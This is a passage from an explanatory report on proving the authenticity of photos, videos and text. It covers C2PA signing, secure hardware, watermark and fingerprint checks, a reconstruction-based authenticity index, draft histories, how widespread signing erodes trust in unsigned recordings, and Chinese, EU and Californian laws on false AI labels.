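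An attacker with a stolen key could also do the reverse and attach a signed statement that a genuine photograph is synthetic. A shared store of manifests could expose this by letting a checker find the photographer's own manifest, which would have an earlier date. No such store exists yet, and it would protect only photographers who had already signed their pictures.

### Secure hardware

Young and colleagues argue that an ordinary offline camera or computer can't provide high-confidence results. A computer's owner can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Even if the hardware prevents anyone from copying the key, it does little to stop an unauthorized program from using it. An attacker could therefore give the signing program a false description and get back a valid signature. Young and colleagues expect signing on insecure devices to produce,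 among other results, "non-AI content that is marked as synthetic".

Their remedy is a secure enclave, a protected area of the device that runs separately from its main software. The enclave would hold the key and assemble the manifest, and the device would also need to protect the path the picture takes to reach it. This is fairly practical on phones, because Android and iOS can detect a compromised operating system and confirm that the expected signing program is running. It is much harder on personal computers, where many applications would need redesigning.

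Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a certificate can also show how secure the signing device is. A viewer could then give less weight to a signature from an unprotected laptop than to one from a secure phone, but there is no settled way to display the difference. Even with a perfectly secure camera, a signed photo that appears to show a street could be a photo of a picture of one.

### Combining records, watermarks and fingerprints

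In their January 2026 analysis for Microsoft, Young and colleagues worked out how confident a checker can be when a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint give different results. They assumed that the provider had made and signed the file in a secure data center and had stored its manifest where a checker could find it using either the watermark or the fingerprint. Of the 60 possible combinations of results they listed, 20 gave high confidence. The table groups all 60 by the best evidence available.

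| Best evidence available | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and matches the file exactly | 16 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the file exactly | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest that doesn't match | 10 | Low |
| Only the fingerprint finds a match | 18 | Lowest |
| None of the three gives a usable result | 12 | None |

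This doesn't mean that a third of files would give a high-confidence result, because the combinations aren't equally common and most files today have no manifest. High confidence here means only that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged. The statements are reliable only if the signer is honest and the signing process was secure.

Both routes to high confidence depend on an exact match between hashes. A watermark alone can't provide one, because its purpose is to survive changes to the file. If someone crops a demonstrator out of a picture, the watermark may remain while the hash no longer matches. Watermark detection is also probabilistic, and an attacker may be able to forge a watermark.

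The hash check limits the damage from watermark forgery. If an attacker copies a watermark from a generated picture onto a genuine photograph, the watermark leads to the manifest for the generated picture, and the hashes won't match. Software that shows only high-confidence results, as Young and colleagues recommend, would therefore not label the photograph as AI-made, but a tool that reports any watermark it finds would.

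Because the check is so strict, many legitimate copies fail too. A newspaper that shrinks a signed photograph for its website changes the hash, so readers can't validate the smaller version unless the newspaper signs it again. Low-confidence results can still help an investigator find the original, and Young and colleagues want forensic specialists to have access to these results.

Public watermark detectors are at risk of oracle attacks, in which an attacker may learn from repeated queries how to remove a watermark or add it to another file. Young and colleagues suggest safeguards such as using several watermarks or separate keys, so that learning one signal doesn't reveal the others. For detectors that judge a picture's appearance, they recommend limiting the number of queries, restricting access to known partners and withholding confidence scores. The experiments on text watermarks support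 withholding scores, since forgers did far better with detailed scores than with yes-or-no answers.

### A test that can decline to judge

A photograph with no signature leaves a checker with only its contents to examine. The test that Hashmi and colleagues propose as an alternative to ordinary detectors works by asking an image generator to reproduce the picture:

1. The software works backwards through the generator to find an input that should recreate the picture, then produces a reconstruction.
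2. It measures how closely the reconstruction resembles the original.
3. It converts the result into an authenticity index between 0 and 1.
4. If the index reaches a threshold, the software certifies the picture. Otherwise it calls the picture "plausibly deniable", meaning that a generator could have made something very like it.

The index is

A = 1 / (1 + e^(0.9s))

where s = −0.0181 × PSNR + 1.380 × SSIM − 4.058 × (1 − LPIPS) + 8.066 × CLIP.

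PSNR measures agreement between pixels, and SSIM compares the structure of the two pictures. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different they look, while CLIP compares their subject matter. Suppose a portrait reconstructs well, with a PSNR of 20, an SSIM of 0.6, an LPIPS of 0.4 and a CLIP similarity of 0.9. Its index is about 0.008. A crowded street that reconstructs badly, with values of 15, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, gets about 0.041. (These values are invented.)

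Two of the weights are negative, so a closer match on PSNR or LPIPS raises the index. The index therefore does not simply treat pictures that are hard to reproduce as real. An optimization program chose the weights because they separated real from generated pictures in a test collection, and a different collection might produce different weights.

The "safety" threshold for the generator Stable Diffusion 3 is 0.0365, which is meant to let only 1% of generated pictures through. The "security" threshold, 0.038, is meant to keep the same error rate when attackers have altered the pictures to raise their scores. The portrait would fail at both thresholds, and the street would pass at both.

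The test resisted attack much better than the detectors that ended up flagging nearly every real photograph. Attacks with the same limit on pixel changes made the scores of real and generated pictures overlap somewhat more, but the scores stayed largely separate. Hashmi and colleagues also generated 100 pictures from one prompt and attacked the one with the highest index, 0.0148. The attack raised its index only to 0.0154, less than half of either threshold. One prompt is a small sample, and they acknowledge that an attacker with unlimited resources could defeat the test.

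Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph would try to lower its index. The photograph could lose its certificate, but the test would return no verdict rather than label it fake. That is an improvement over an ordinary detector, although an accuser could still quote the words "plausibly deniable".

However, the test certifies very few pictures. Hashmi and colleagues collected about 3,000 images from Reddit and scored them using Stable Diffusion 3. With a threshold set for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, 1,116 passed. With thresholds set for four newer generators or variants, only 55 to 79 passed, or roughly 2% to 3%. They conclude that as generators improve, fewer pictures can be authenticated this way. But they reconstructed every image with the same generator and changed only the threshold, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how well each generator could reproduce the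 images.

So few certificates also make the 1% error rate more serious than it sounds. If half the pictures submitted are generated, and the test certifies 2% to 3% of real ones and 1% of generated ones, only about 65% to 72% of its certificates will be correct. If a tenth are generated, at least 94% will be. (This assumes that the Reddit images were all real and typical of what people submit.)

The test also requires access to a generator's inner workings and a new threshold for each generator. A certificate means that the generator tested would probably not have produced the picture, but a newer one might. The certificate is therefore weaker than a signature, which connects the picture to a device. It can still help with old photographs taken without a signature, especially those of detailed or blurred scenes, which tend to be hardest to reconstruct.

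### Drafts and version histories

Text has no equivalent of a camera that records the moment of creation. A C2PA manifest can accompany an Office document or a PDF, but it is lost when someone pastes a paragraph into an email. Writers and programmers therefore have to rely mainly on records of how the work developed.

Suppose a detector flags a student's essay, but the word processor's history shows 40 versions over nine days, in which the student misreads a source, corrects the mistake and moves the conclusion twice. This is much better evidence than another detector's score, because a dishonest student would have had to invent the whole sequence. A history in which 1,500 finished words appear at once is less helpful, but it doesn't prove cheating, because the student may have written the essay by hand or in another program.

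Even a detailed history records only what someone typed, so a patient cheat could copy out a chatbot's answer and add some false starts. Asking the student to explain particular changes would make this harder to get away with.

Programmers often have better records because they save their work as a series of small, described changes. Git, the usual tool for this, lets the user set the date on a change, but a hosting service's own record of when it received the change is harder to fake. A writer can get similar protection by sending each draft, or just its hash, to a trusted person or service. In a later dispute, the recipient's dated record shows that the draft existed by that date. This would help the student whose teacher planted a paraphrase in a chatbot's log.

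An untouched original can expose tampering with a copy, but it doesn't prove who wrote the text, so the owner still benefits from having the drafts.

### People who have no such proof

Many honest people can't produce any of this evidence. Someone who films an atrocity on an old phone may have no way to sign the video, and may have to delete the original for safety after sending it to a friend. Young and colleagues, who mention people documenting human rights abuses without provenance tools, also want devices to sign offline, because internet connections are often unreliable in dangerous places.

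AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a summary from an archive of AI laws, lists signing duties for makers of cameras, phones and recorders. These duties apply to devices produced from January 2028, so older phones without signing will remain in use for years.

These people would also bear the cost if the spread of signing made unsigned recordings easier to dismiss. The formula that Darapaneni and colleagues use gives the chance that an unsigned recording is genuine after a detector has passed it:

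P(genuine) = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − t)]

Here π is the share of recordings that are synthetic, c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, f is the detector's false-positive rate and t is its true-positive rate. The table uses their values of 5% for f and 90% for t.

| Genuine recordings that are signed | Chance of being genuine if 10% of recordings are synthetic | Chance of being genuine if 30% are synthetic |
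|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% |
| Half | 98% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 46% | 18% |

The unsigned recording is the same in every row, but it becomes less credible because signing removes other genuine recordings from the unsigned group and leaves all the fakes.

An attack that makes a detector flag a genuine recording leaves its owner in a far worse position. If 30% of recordings are synthetic and nobody signs theirs, a flagged recording has an 11% chance of being genuine. If 90% of genuine recordings are signed, a flagged recording without a signature has only a 1.3% chance. A viewer who trusted these figures and didn't know about such attacks would almost certainly reject a real recording that someone had altered to trigger the detector.

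Darapaneni and colleagues call unsigned material's loss of credibility "a price on not signing" and don't consider it a defect. They expect it to encourage campaigns to sign whatever they want people to believe. This is reasonable for a political party with a press office, but a witness who can't sign loses credibility too.

A careful viewer can reduce the unfairness by considering how common signing is among people like the witness. If 90% of genuine recordings worldwide are signed but only 10% of those from a war zone are, the 10% figure is the relevant one. With 30% of recordings synthetic, the unsigned video then has a 95% chance of being genuine, not 69%. This requires knowing that the video came from the war zone, which may be the point in dispute. The calculation also assumes that viewers reason this way, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that most voters probably don't.

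### Laws on false AI labels

China has the clearest ban on forged AI labels. Its labeling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Article 10 forbids maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing the required labels, or providing tools for doing so, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A law firm summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*, uses "forge" instead of "fabricate". The article also forbids harming other people's lawful rights through improper labeling, which seems to cover labeling a rival's real photograph as synthetic.

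Other parts of the Chinese rules could help an attacker. If a user declares that an upload is AI-generated, the platform must warn viewers that it might be, even if the file's metadata contains no such label. A person could repost a genuine video, declare it synthetic and get an official-looking warning without fooling any detector. Platforms must also label content as "suspected" if they find traces of generation, so an attacker who tricks a detector into finding them could get the same result. In both cases the platform adds information about the content to the file's metadata, so the mistake might remain when the file is shared elsewhere.

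Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI output detectable. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), this duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. It now covers both old and new systems, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 50(2) doesn't forbid a member of the public from putting a false mark on a genuine file.

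The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. Companies that sign this voluntary code must prohibit users from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. Rewriting a photograph's signed record might count as tampering, but adding a watermark to an unmarked photograph doesn't obviously count. The prohibition is also only part of a company's terms of use. Signatories must also preserve existing metadata, as far as technically possible, when someone gives their tool a file to edit. This would help a photographer if an attacker put their picture through an AI editor to make a trivial change.

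The code requires that users be able to download a detector's result in a signed form that includes the time and a hash of the file it checked. This could settle many arguments about flags, because an accused photographer could compare that hash with the original file's. If the hashes differed, the accuser had tested a different version of the file.

California's AI Transparency Act also focuses on providers. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the first duties began on 2 August 2026 for services with more than one million monthly users. The state amended the law on 30 September, with immediate effect. The new text, published by CalMatters (2026), removes the size threshold and requires a hidden disclosure that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". This standard applies to the provider's technology, and the disclosure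 rules don't ban other people from forging the mark.

The amendment does make accurate labels less misleading. The hidden disclosure must now state whether the AI system created the content or altered it, which would distinguish an invented scene from a retouched photograph. Providers also don't have to mark minor modifications, including cropping, sharpening and changes to brightness or color. Erasing an object isn't on the list, so an attacker could still remove some litter from a real photograph to get it marked, but the mark would have to describe the picture as altered.

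California and the EU code both require free detection tools that are generally open to the public, despite the risk of oracle attacks. But California allows reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse, and the EU code lets companies restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, because those watermarks are less reliable.

Someone who forges an AI label in Europe or California might still break a more general law, such as one against fraud or defamation. The victim would have to prove more than the forgery, for instance that the false label damaged their reputation.
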